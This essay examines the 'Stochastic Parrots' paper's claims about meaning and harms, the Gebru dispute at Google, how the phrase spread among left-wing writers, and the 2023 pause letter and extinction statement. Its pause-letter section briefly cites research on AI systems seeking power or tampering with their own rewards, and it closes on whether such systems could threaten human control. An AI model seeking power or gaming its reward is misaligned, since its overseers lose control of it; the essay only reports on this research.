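Bender and colleagues also worried about "value-lock", in which a trained model keeps the language of its training text while social movements change how people talk. Black Lives Matter, for example, changed how Wikipedia's editors covered police shootings. They thought that even large corporations probably could not afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up, but they underestimated how much the corporations would spend. Stanford HAI counts 19 notable models from OpenAI in 2025 alone, although a new model doesn't always require a complete retraining.

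The authors' remedy for all these problems was to budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as the budget could cover. They called the alternative "documentation debt", meaning a dataset too large for anyone to describe afterwards. The leading companies have done the opposite of what the authors proposed. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose even the size of the training data for several of their largest models. Outsiders can test what such a model writes, but they can seldom trace it to the text it came from.

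### Research effort and benchmarks

After BERT posted record scores on tests designed to measure language understanding and common sense, many researchers turned to studying it or trying to beat it. About 26% of the papers that Bender and colleagues sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited it. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that this effort would be better spent on methods that capture meaning, and on data small enough to curate and available for more languages. Over 90% of the world's languages, which together have more than a billion speakers, had little or no language technology.

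"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when a language model takes tests of language understanding, and gave two reasons. First, other researchers had removed accidental clues from the test questions, such as a word that appeared more often in correct answers, and had shown that the models were relying on those clues. Second, according to the octopus argument of the year before, a system trained only on the form of language has no access to meaning.

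The experiments are good evidence about BERT and those tests. They can't show that every language model will rely on such clues, since a later model might pass the repaired test. The octopus argument covers every model trained only on text, but only for those who accept its premises. Bender and colleagues conflated the two when they asked what we learn if a large model can "cheat its way through tests meant to require language understanding". A model that gets the answers right is cheating only if we already know that it doesn't understand. Researchers can find a test's flaws if it has any, but high scores on a sound test would need another explanation.

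### The sentence behind the phrase

Outside the title, the phrase "stochastic parrot" first appears on the eighth of the paper's ten pages of argument, in a discussion of why people find generated text convincing. The authors describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". These are forms that the model has "observed in its vast training data", and it joins them by using probabilities about which ones go together, "but without any reference to meaning".

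"Haphazardly" is the most dismissive word in the sentence and fits badly with the rest of it. A model that follows detailed probabilities learned from hundreds of gigabytes of text is not haphazard in the ordinary sense, even if the software draws each token at random from those probabilities. If the word means that a model does not plan what it will write, that is a claim about the model's internal workings that researchers can test.

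The phrase "observed in its vast training data" has a trivial reading and a strong one. If the forms are single words or tokens, the model's training data does contain nearly all of them, but a novelist has also seen nearly every word she uses, and this does not limit what either the model or the novelist can write. If the forms are longer passages, the sentence describes a collage of other people's text. Researchers can check this by searching the training data for the model's output, but only if the developers give them access. "Stitching together sequences" suggests the strong reading, and "parrot" goes further, since a parrot repeats what it has heard while the sentence describes a system that recombines it.

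The phrase "without any reference to meaning" follows from Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, under which a program without intentions does not use meaning, however well it writes. Test results therefore can't refute the claim, and it implies nothing about how well a model performs. Readers who don't know the definition will probably think the phrase means that nothing in the model corresponds to what the words refer to, which is a factual claim and might be false.

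Just before this sentence, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" makes a stronger claim, that generated text has no communicative intent behind it and is not grounded in "any model of the world" or of what the reader is thinking. The reason given is that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and that the machine cannot do so. This may be a reason to deny that a language model has communicative intent, but not that it has a model of the world, because one can work out a great deal about the world from text without sharing thoughts with anybody. Whether a language model does so is a question for experiments, and in 2021 the authors cited none that settled it. They could reply that "grounded" means connected to the world through something other than text, which would make the claim one about definitions again. But they wrote "any model of the world", and Bender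 repeated the claim in her 2022 slides.

According to a footnote, a test for communicative intent is whether the system, "or the organization deploying the system", is accountable for the truth of what it produces. The result therefore depends partly on law and company policy, and could change without any change to the model.

### Text that nobody answers for

Bender and colleagues wrote that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder" because people who read generated text supply the meaning themselves, as A did with the octopus's replies. They warned that fluent text could enter a conversation with no one responsible for its truth.

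"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its most concrete case from 2017, when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" in Arabic into "attack them" in Hebrew. The software wasn't a chatbot, and the man had meant something by his post, but the police took the fluent translation for his own words. The paper also describes a study in which GPT-3 wrote in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. It warns that extremists could fill a message board with such posts to make potential recruits feel surrounded by people who agreed with them. Its other examples are automatic term papers and stereotypes that a model learns from old text and repeats in new text, from which the next model learns them. Few people had used such systems in 2021, so apart from the arrest, these were mostly forecasts supported by demonstrations of what the models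 could write.

The last risk on the list is that a model can reveal personal information from its training data, which doesn't depend on readers being fooled. Researchers had extracted such information by prompting a language model until it reproduced its training text, and larger models revealed more than smaller ones. The word "parrot" is literally accurate when a model repeats text it has memorised, but the finding doesn't show that models produce most of their text this way. How much a 2026 model would reveal depends on more than its size, since developers can also filter its training data and its answers. Secrecy about training data makes this hard to check, because a researcher who gets a telephone number from a chatbot needs to know whether it was in the data or the model made it up.

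### Recommendations

Bender and colleagues wanted researchers to plan before building a model. They said researchers should estimate the energy and money it will need, report what it actually used, and judge it on efficiency as well as accuracy. Researchers should also choose data to suit the task and document it. Before starting, a team should hold a "pre-mortem", in which members imagine that the project has failed and work out why. The team should also consult the people the system could affect, including those who will never use it.

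"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" did not propose a ban. It considered what would be lost if the field backed away from ever larger models, using the example of automatic captions for deaf people, which rely on speech recognition that language models had helped to improve. It suggested looking for other ways to get the same benefit. If large models proved necessary, it suggested reducing the harm with regulation or with watermarks that would make generated text detectable. Here it distinguished language models "used as stochastic parrots" from the same models used in speech recognition. So in at least one place the phrase refers to one use of the technology, producing text for people to read.

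Developers took up few of these proposals. In her 2022 slides, Bender asked whether the development of large models had slowed down and whether documentation had become more common. She answered "No" to the first and "Yes, but…" to the second. Luccioni and colleagues found that direct reporting of energy or emissions peaked in 2022, at 10% of notable models, and then fell. In May 2025, models whose developers had disclosed nothing about either handled 84% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Small developers are no better at disclosure. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) found that less than 0.2% of the models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them, had any information about their environmental footprint.

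The advice to curate data has held up better on technical grounds. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, an openly documented model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, matches it on several benchmarks, and attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of OLMo's data. The result supports the view that researchers had neglected alternatives to increasing model size, though it doesn't show that size is useless.

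### How much of the paper concerns understanding

| Part of the paper | Claim it supports | What could settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy and money | Harms | Measurements of power, emissions and spending |
| Web text and bias | Harms | Studies of the data and of what models write |
| Benchmarks | Meaning, with some capability | Better tests for particular models; for all models, a definition of meaning |
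| The "stochastic parrot" sentence | Meaning | Experiments on planning, copying and world models; a definition for "without any reference to meaning" |
| Text that nobody answers for | Harms | Documented cases and studies of readers |
| Passing remarks on hype and the rush for size | Industry | The paper offers little evidence either way |

Most of the paper is about harms, and most of those would remain even if language models understood language. Data centres would use the same electricity. A model that understood racist text could still repeat it, and one that understood its readers would be more useful to an extremist recruiter. The paper does link the harms to meaning, arguing that people trust generated text when they wrongly assume that somebody meant it. But even if the model understood the text, readers could still trust it too much and the company could still take no responsibility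 for it.

Bender and colleagues made only a limited claim about what language models can do. They wrote that the models succeed only in tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", without saying which tasks. They did not list things that models would never do, and they accepted that larger models kept getting better scores. They said even less about the industry. They hoped to reduce hype that misleads the public, and described institutions "seemingly competing" to build the largest model, but they did not call the business a fraud or a bubble.

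The autocomplete view therefore rests on one sentence from the paper and a conclusion that its authors did not draw. The words "haphazardly" and "parrot" do suggest that conclusion, because they make the technology sound feeble. But the authors were worried because the text was good enough to fool people and easy enough to spread. They wrote that applications which convincingly imitate humans bring a "risk of extreme harms", and they asked for research on those harms before anyone built more such applications.

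## December 2020 to 2024: how the phrase reached left-wing readers

Most people first heard the phrase "stochastic parrots" in news reports about Google. By the time the paper came out in March 2021, Google had parted with two of its authors and the press had been covering the dispute for three months.

### The dispute at Google

In September 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, asked Bender whether she had written anything about the ethics of the new language models. Bender hadn't, so they decided to write something together. That month Gebru and Mitchell also learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of the technology without inviting anyone from their team. People at Google knew about the paper, and Jeff Dean, the company's head of AI research, told Gebru that he "would definitely learn from reading it", according to Simonite's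 (2021) Wired article *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*.

In late November, Megan Kacholia, an executive, summoned Gebru to a video meeting and ordered her to retract the paper or remove her own name and those of several colleagues by the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, then read her objections from a document that Kacholia had told him not to send her. By Gebru's account, the document included no requests for specific changes. The objections were that the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak, and that Google had "engineered" its own uses of language models to avoid the problems it described. Gebru sent back six pages of replies.

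On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she told Kacholia she would remove her name from the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave once she was sure her team could cope. In the second, sent to a mailing list for women at Google's main AI lab, she accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because the documents made no difference. The next day Kacholia rejected her conditions and ended her employment at once, adding that parts of the second email were not how a Google manager should behave. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned.

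Dean gave the company's reasons in an email to staff, published in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback. He also wrote that it ignored research on making large models more efficient and less biased. But Gebru wrote in her own email that she had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers and had told the public relations and policy staff about it before she began writing. In MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, said that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". The draft had 128 references, and the conference's reviewers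 soon accepted it.

Dean had a point about energy. The paper's figure of 284 tonnes was far too high, as Google engineers, including Dean, showed the following year. But authors can normally correct a wrong figure without losing their jobs. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper or why. Some of the people he spoke to suspected a commercial motive, because Google was building language models into its search engine. Others thought that rival teams working on responsible AI had felt encroached upon. Gebru acknowledges that she had also made enemies at Google by confronting people about racism and sexism, so the paper may have prompted her removal without being the main reason for it.

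After Gebru left, Mitchell wrote a script to retrieve notes from her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory. Google locked her out of her account in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) quotes the company as saying she had broken its code of conduct and removed "confidential business-sensitive documents" and other employees' private data. The day it fired Mitchell, Google told its staff that it had finished investigating Gebru's exit. It did not release the findings but announced that executives' pay would depend partly on diversity.

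### The protest and the founding of DAIR

In an open letter supporting Gebru, Google employees and outsiders accused the company of racism, "research censorship" and "a retaliatory firing". By the evening of 3 December, more than 200 employees and a similar number of outsiders had signed it, according to KUNC (2020). A day later, MIT Technology Review put the numbers at over 1,400 employees and 1,900 others. By 9 December the total had passed 5,300, including more than 2,200 employees, as Fortune (2020) reported. About 2,700 employees and 4,300 others eventually signed. Most of Google's workforce of well over 100,000 did not.

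Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Google's chief executive to question his commitment to preventing harm from AI. The organisers of the conference that had accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at a Canadian university, turned down a $60,000 grant from the company. Simonite writes that when Stark applied, he had thought of Gebru and Mitchell's team as a "strong example" of what researchers could do inside a corporation.

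On 2 December 2021, exactly a year after her departure, Gebru launched the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (DAIR). It started with $3.7 million and planned to earn more from consulting on AI ethics, according to Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021). Its work was to centre on the communities that AI was most likely to harm. DAIR's founding announcement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute On Anniversary of Ouster*, lists its funders as the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation. Gebru said in the announcement that people had come to think of AI as superhuman, inevitable and beyond their control, and that it needed "to be brought back down to earth". She meant that people had made AI and could decide to make it differently, not that it was unimportant. But someone who thought the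 technology was a fraud could have said the same thing, and the two views are easy to confuse.

### How a technical phrase acquired a politics

In December 2020 people were arguing about whether Google could be trusted to study the harm done by its own products, and hardly anyone was arguing about whether language models understood language. MIT Technology Review's summary of the draft mentions parrots only in the paper's title. It covers energy, biased data, wasted research effort and the danger of deceptive text, and states without argument that most AI researchers "acknowledge" that the models don't understand what they write. Many researchers who read leaked copies found the paper unremarkable.

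Readers on the left could easily follow this argument and form an opinion on it without a view on the philosophy of meaning. One of the world's largest companies had removed a Black woman, known for research showing that facial recognition often failed on dark-skinned women, after she criticised a technology it hoped to profit from. Much of her last email to colleagues was about hiring. She wrote that only about 14% of her organisation's recent hires were women, and that Bengio had reached 39% despite having "zero incentive" to do so.

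The phrase probably became political because people judged the paper by their opinion of the dispute. Anyone who thought Google had treated Gebru badly had a reason to trust what she had written, and anyone who then said that language models might understand something could seem to be taking Google's side. Neither inference is sound. Google could have mistreated Gebru even if she was wrong, and she could have been right about the harms but wrong about what the models would become. This account is a guess, since no survey measured whether readers reasoned this way, but it would explain why a phrase from computational linguistics appealed to people with no interest in the field.

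Later accounts simplified the story in a way that helped the phrase spread. In *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Tireless Bullshitters, and Persuasive Imposters*, an essay for The New York Review of Books, the science writer James Gleick (2025) writes that Google ordered Gebru and Mitchell to take their names off the paper and that they refused and "resigned or were fired". But Gebru had offered to take hers off on certain conditions, and Google's stated reason for firing Mitchell was her handling of documents. Weil, in her profile of Bender, places both women's departures after the paper came out, but both had already gone. Without these details, the story is that Google fired two women for telling the truth about its product, and readers can take "stochastic parrot" to be that truth.

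Alex Hanna, a sociologist on the same Google team, also left the company and later wrote *The AI Con* with Bender. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, who had left Google in 2019 after clashing with the company, told Simonite she expected a clearer split between research done inside technology companies and outside them. Some of the best-known critics of language models now had neither an industry employer to restrain them nor daily contact with the people building the models.

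### 2021: Science for the People

One of the first left-wing magazines to discuss the paper was Science for the People, which grew out of the radical scientists' movement of the Vietnam War years. In their 2021 article *Stochastic Parrots*, Sánchez García and Gasser explained the paper to the magazine's readers, describing the technology more carefully than many later writers did. They asked readers to imagine a model trained only on the Bible. In that text, 75 different words can follow "In the", most commonly "day", and the model picks one as if rolling a weighted 75-sided die.

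Sánchez García and Gasser kept almost all of the harms described in the paper, including the arrested Palestinian man, the carbon emissions and the dominance of English. They wrote that the output of large models had "no communicative goal, no genuine meaning at all" behind it. But they did not claim that this limited what the models could do, and wrote that there was "no doubt that the performance of the big LMs is impressive". The danger they saw was that someone could use a parrot to flood public debate with convincing text.

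Some of their changes were accidental. They put what "training a large neural LM costs" at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, without mentioning that the estimate was for a search through many designs. MIT Technology Review had mentioned the search but told readers to treat the figures as minimums.

The conclusion was a deliberate addition. Bender and her co-authors had asked other researchers to plan more carefully, while Sánchez García and Gasser told their readers to have "no illusions about Big Tech", whose talk of ethics they called a cover for profit. They valued the paper for helping to expose companies such as Google and Facebook "for what they really are". The article opens with the dismissals, which made this a natural reading. Sánchez García and Gasser still wanted researchers to work towards "a deeper understanding of meaning" and to build small systems for languages that the companies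 neglected, with the help of the people who speak them.

### 2022: from harm to minds

In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, announced that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. Many journalists looking for an expert to explain why it wasn't called Bender. The main list on her website's *Media* page, which links to her press coverage, has 27 print articles from 2022, eight of them from June. She also wrote in the Guardian about how programs that resemble people abuse our empathy.

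This changed what people used the phrase for. In 2021 the headlines in her list covered topics such as the climate, Google's treatment of its staff, and a plan to replace search results with generated answers. In 2022 many were about whether a machine had come to life. "Stochastic parrot" is a quick answer to that question but a much less complete response to the earlier topics. A reader who first saw the phrase in 2022 could easily take it for a theory of machine minds with no connection to carbon emissions or bias.

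OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Four days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The joke implies that people also produce speech by recombining what they have heard. If so, a stochastic parrot can be intelligent, and the phrase doesn't describe a model's limits. Altman offered no evidence for this view of human speech, and Bender offered little against it. She told Weil that people who make this comparison want so badly to believe in intelligent machines that they are willing to "devalue" themselves to match what a model can do. That may be a fair objection to the attitude behind the comparison, but it doesn't show whether the comparison is accurate.

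Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had tweeted that people were parrots, and a linguist had replied that people were worth more than that. By then, both were treating the phrase as a claim about minds, and it had become easy for readers to take sides over it. Gleick thought the tweet less childish than it sounded, because the psychologist B. F. Skinner had said something similar half a century earlier, but readers who already distrusted Altman were unlikely to make that connection.

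### 2023: wider fame, and two critics with other arguments

Weil's profile of Bender appeared in New York magazine in March 2023, when over 100 million people had tried ChatGPT. New York is a general-interest magazine, but the profile raised concerns familiar to left-leaning readers. In 2016, during Donald Trump's presidential campaign and the Black Lives Matter protests, Bender had resolved to take some small political action every day, and had begun by promoting the work of Black women who criticised AI. She objected to the word "intelligence" partly because of its history in white supremacist thought. Weil also described workers in Kenya whom OpenAI's contractor paid about $2 an hour to read and label descriptions of child abuse and other horrors.

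Weil also wrote that language models are "great at mimicry and bad at facts" because, like the octopus in Bender and Koller's story, they have no access to the things that words refer to. If that caused the errors, a reader would expect them to continue for as long as the models learned from text. The explanation was reasonable in early 2023, when ChatGPT often made things up. But it turned a claim about meaning into a prediction about performance, which later models could prove wrong.

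Doubt on the left also came from Noam Chomsky, the world's most famous linguist and one of the most famous American leftists, who published an essay in the New York Times with two colleagues that same month. They argued that ChatGPT matches statistical patterns, whereas a human mind looks for explanations, and that such a program could learn languages impossible for children as easily as it learns real ones. Their argument came from Chomsky's long-held view that people are born with a capacity for grammar. Bender's argument is about what speakers intend and how listeners work it out, so the two linguists reached a similar verdict on chatbots from quite different theories of language.

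In May 2023 Naomi Klein, whose books on corporate power are widely read on the left, wrote in the Guardian that technology executives were the ones hallucinating when they promised that AI would solve the climate crisis and free everyone from drudgery. She described the companies' use of the world's writing and art as theft. Her case consists of the industry and harms claims. She said the technology could do a great deal of good in a different economic system, which suggests she did not think it was useless. Many of the people who read Bender that year also read Chomsky or Klein, so it is hard to say how much of their opinion came from the "stochastic parrot" description.

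In January 2024 the American Dialect Society voted "stochastic parrot" the AI-related word of the year for 2023. The vote shows that the phrase was well known among people interested in words, many of them linguists like Bender, but it is not evidence about the left. A Wall Street Journal column that month called it, in the headline, a name for AI that "sounds a bit less intelligent", which is a fair guide to how the general public understood it by then.

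### How far it travelled

The paper had been cited around 8,000 times by early 2026, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's Transformer essay on the left and AI. That is a very large number for a paper with no new experiments. But citations measure attention from academics, including those who cite the paper to disagree with it.

Bender's list is a better guide to press coverage. The table shows the number of print articles in the list's main section. It excludes interviews, profiles, broadcasts and podcasts.

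| Year | Articles | Common subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 9 | GPT-3; Gebru's departure from Google |
| 2021 | 18 | The turmoil at Google; environmental cost; search |
| 2022 | 27 | The supposedly sentient chatbot; ChatGPT |
| 2023 | 61 | ChatGPT; the open letter calling for a pause in AI development; regulation |
| 2024 | 32 | False answers from chatbots and search engines |

Bender says the list was complete up to November 2020 and selective after that, so her coverage grew at least as much as the list shows. The dispute at Google doubled her coverage, and without it the paper might have remained a well-regarded conference paper. ChatGPT increased her coverage more, because it gave most people a reason to care what a language model was.

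The list also helps to date the phrase's arrival on the left. Its earliest print article from an American left-wing magazine appeared in The Nation in December 2023. Bender had already appeared on podcasts that year, in April on Tech Won't Save Us, a left-wing programme about the technology industry, in an episode called "ChatGPT Is Not Intelligent", and in May on The New Republic's podcast. In These Times, Truthout and Britain's Morning Star followed in 2025, around the time of her book. For the first two years after the paper, she mostly talked to technology reporters and general newspapers, and the left-wing press began to cover her in numbers only after other outlets had. The list is incomplete, since it includes only coverage that she knew about and chose to link to, and it omits the article in Science for the People.

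### From "parrot" to "autocomplete"

The parrot metaphor includes a warning about bigotry in the training text because, as Simonite explains the paper's title, a real parrot doesn't know the implications of the bad language it repeats. Autocomplete, the phone feature that suggests the next word and often gets it wrong, seems harmless and slightly stupid. People who replaced the parrot with autocomplete were still saying that language models don't understand language, but they had dropped much of the reason to worry about it.

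In his essay of July 2025, Gleick quotes the paper's definition of a stochastic parrot in full and calls it "harsh but precise". His own starting point, however, is a 1950 experiment in which the mathematician Claude Shannon asked his wife, Betty, to guess a passage from a detective story one letter at a time. She got 69% of the letters right. Gleick then describes his word processor, which offers to finish "processor" once he has typed "proc", and calls chatbots "prediction machines" that extend Shannon's method with more text and more computing power. He writes that the software is "essentially just predicting what the next word or phrase ought to be", adds that "that's all it is", and finds it uncanny that chatbots sound so clever.

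The 2021 definition has no equivalent of those last four words. Gleick also writes that language models "lack the ability to make mental models of the world". Bender and her co-authors had made a similar claim, but about text from the models of their day. By 2025 researchers had run experiments on whether language models have this ability, and Gleick cites none of them. But he also accepts that most of what chatbots write is "correct, or good enough", describes the low-paid workers who label their output, and takes seriously the companies' aim of making much of the white-collar workforce redundant.

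Kagan-Kans collected shorter versions from other publications. A writer in The New Republic described chatbots as programs that "simply 'predict' the next word", but mentioned in the same sentence the "vast computational resources, data, and labor" this takes, and so kept some of the harms the paper described. The writer in The Nation who compared AI's knowledge to a calculator's added that this "is why it cannot be counted on to learn" as a human would. The writer thus used a claim about meaning to support one about capability. In The Atlantic, Tyler Austin Harper, who describes himself as a leftist, wrote that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything, which extends the claim to every future model.

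The n+1 passage is harder to classify because the magazine's editors denied that language models offer judgement or intelligence but credited them with "unrivaled pattern-processing power", which most people wouldn't say of autocomplete. In the autumn of 2025 the magazine also predicted that the technology's improvement, "already slowing", would stall. Kagan-Kans points out that three much stronger models came out within weeks.

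The shortest version he found is a social media post with more than 70,000 likes. Its author complained that people don't know how ChatGPT works, and explained, "It autocompletes sentences. It makes things up." The post keeps only one of the paper's concerns, false information, and turns a warning about how easily people trust fluent text into a reason to think the program useless. It is still decent advice for someone about to rely on a chatbot for a fact, but it leaves out nearly everything the technology can do.

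These quotations were collected by a critic who was looking for them, and a sentence taken from an essay can mislead, as reading Gleick's in full shows. They show that the autocomplete view appeared in several of the left's leading magazines, but not how many of their articles took it. They also don't all derive from the parrots paper. The connection is clear for Gleick, who quotes it, and for Harper, whose article is on Bender's list. But whoever wrote the social media post may never have heard of the paper, since anyone who owns a phone and knows that chatbots predict words could think of the comparison independently.

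On Bluesky, a social network that many left-leaning users joined after leaving X, there was some pressure to agree. In May 2025 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, said he would post less there because discussing AI had become "really fraught". A fairly well-known left-wing journalist replied that perhaps they could "chase him off the goddamn earth too". This is one exchange, and people are rude about most subjects on social media. But if those who disagree leave, the remaining users will see more agreement than there is.

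### Why the audience was receptive

Kagan-Kans offers several explanations for why the left was so receptive to the autocomplete view, most of them based on the opinion of one person he interviewed. Some are much more convincing than others.

Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy writer who doesn't hold the autocomplete view himself, blames cryptocurrency. In the decade before ChatGPT, he says, the technology industry seemed fixated on blockchains, which turned out to be "completely useless" for producing anything. People who had seen this had good reason to doubt the industry's next promises. The failed promises are well documented, as are those about the metaverse, the virtual world on which Meta spent billions. But there is no evidence that they changed opinions of AI, such as a survey showing that people who disliked cryptocurrency were more likely to dismiss chatbots. The explanation also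 applies to people of any politics, so it could account for a difference between left and right only if the left was already more hostile to cryptocurrency. That is plausible, but Bruenig doesn't show it.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, has spent years discussing the subject with left-leaning intellectuals. He says they notice that executives warn that their technology might destroy the world and then build it. To someone new to the subject, he says, this suggests that the executives are either "complete psychopaths" or don't believe what they say. In early 2023, for example, while OpenAI was racing to sell its models, Altman said that the worst outcome of AI was "lights out for all of us". There is some evidence that people drew the conclusion Ó hÉigeartaigh describes. One of the 2023 headlines in Bender's list, from the technology site Motherboard,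 describes AI executives as warning of extinction while "trying to find the guy who did this". But an executive may also sincerely fear the technology and build it anyway because he thinks a less careful rival will otherwise get there first. The danger could still be real even if that reasoning is self-serving.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also thinks that researchers who expected rapid progress tended to leave universities for companies, partly because companies had the computing power, and that the left heard mainly from those who stayed because it listens to academics and distrusts corporations. Statistics support the claim that researchers moved to industry. Stanford's AI Index found that about 65% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2021, up from about 41% ten years earlier. But these figures don't show what the graduates believed about AI, and companies also hired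 sceptics. MIT Technology Review noted that many of the leading experts in AI ethics worked for large technology companies in 2020 because that was where the money was.

The dispute at Google is the best-documented case of such sorting. Three critics, Gebru, Mitchell and Hanna, left the company within about a year of the paper, and critics of industry research gained people who had worked inside it. Yet the universities never became uniformly sceptical. In the 2022 survey, language researchers were split about evenly over whether language models could understand language, and Manning, who disagreed with Bender, was at Stanford. If left-wing readers heard only from Bender's half of the field, editors and podcast hosts must have been partly responsible.

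Slow peer review can't be the main reason writers were still repeating a 2021 description of language models in 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, blames peer review because, he says, the models an academic describes are a generation or two out of date by the time the work is published. Bender and Koller's octopus paper is a good example, since GPT-3 made its tests of GPT-2 outdated the same year. But the parrots paper took only five months to go from submission in October 2020 to publication in March 2021, and AI researchers routinely post their work online before anyone has reviewed it. Writers could have read newer research, much of it free, and magazine essays don't have to wait for peer review.

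Kagan-Kans's list largely leaves out the interests of the people who write for left-wing magazines, which may matter as much as anything on it. Writers, artists and academics were among the first to find that companies had used their work to train programs that could imitate it cheaply. Gleick quotes Robert Gehl, a professor in Toronto, who was "sick to my stomach" that systems built on "stolen work" had undone 20 years of his teaching. Someone in that position has good reason to be angry, and anger makes it tempting to believe that the program is also no good. But Gehl's complaint depends on the program working well, since students could hand in a chatbot's essays only because the essays were good enough to pass.

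## 2023 and 2024: the pause letter and the rejection of extinction risk

The stochastic parrots paper became part of the argument about human extinction in March 2023, when people who feared losing control of AI cited it as evidence in an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), and the paper's authors objected. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the letter. The signatories asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 1,800 people, including Elon Musk, had signed by 31 March, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The total eventually passed 31,000.

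### The citation and the authors' answer

The letter opens with a warning that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could be very dangerous for society. It appeals to extensive research, listing 12 works in a note. The list is alphabetical, so the parrots paper comes first. The others include papers on whether AI systems might seek power or tamper with their own rewards, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and a book by Max Tegmark, the institute's president.

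Gebru wrote on Twitter that the people behind the letter "basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper", the Mail & Guardian reported. Tegmark told Reuters that citing people "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". Even by that standard, the citation was wrong, because Gebru and her coauthors had never endorsed a sentence about "human-competitive intelligence". "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" does describe risks to society, but it attributes them to systems that people mistake for intelligent ones.

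On 31 March, Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell published a reply, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking generated media, which they had proposed in 2021. But they said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals (quoted in Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" persuades people that a sentient being is behind the text, which leads them to trust the text too much and to hold the machine responsible for what its makers have done.

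They blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is one of the most important moral tasks. They said this "dangerous ideology" ignores the harm AI already does: the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. Coldewey (2023), in *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, quotes their demands at length, many of which resemble the institute's.

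| Subject | Pause letter | Parrots paper's authors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated media | Watermarks and records of origin | The same, so that people always know when media is synthetic |
| Responsibility | Liability for harm that AI causes | Builders accountable for what their systems produce |
| Oversight | Audits, certification and tracking of large computing resources | Disclosure of training data and model designs |
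| Work | Institutions to cope with economic disruption | An end to exploitative labour practices |
| Pace | A pause of at least six months | No call for a pause; regulation of companies' choices |

The authors also objected to treating the race towards larger models as a "preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". The signatories did not think it was preordained either, and wrote that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. The two groups agreed on this and on much of the policy, but disagreed about what kind of thing the companies were building.

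Mitchell raised a more practical objection, telling Reuters that nobody could say which systems would count as "more powerful than GPT4". She also said that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". The institute answered critics the same day in an FAQ. It acknowledged that AI systems of any capacity cause discrimination, misinformation, damage to workers and environmental harm, and thanked the scholars who had revealed these problems.

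### The extinction statement

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published the much shorter *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was easy to sign because it contained no demands and no description of how extinction would happen. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories on the day, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible.

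The Center for AI Safety had tried to answer the complaint about present harms in advance, with a comment in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that describes malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks to deal with at the same time as extinction risk. In August, Bender and Alex Hanna replied in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography were the "real threat", and that regulation needed research on such harms, "not glorified press releases about existential risks". An editorial in the journal Nature took a similar position, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes it as calling stories of existential risk "not constructive".

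Critics of both letters argued that a system without understanding can't threaten human control, that talk of doom advertises the product, and that such talk draws attention away from present harms. People often made all three arguments at once, but they are separate, and a weakness in one doesn't count against the others.

### Whether danger requires understanding

Critics rarely spelled out why a stochastic parrot could not threaten human control. They probably reasoned that a system would have to understand its situation and intend to take over, and that a language model neither understands nor intends anything.

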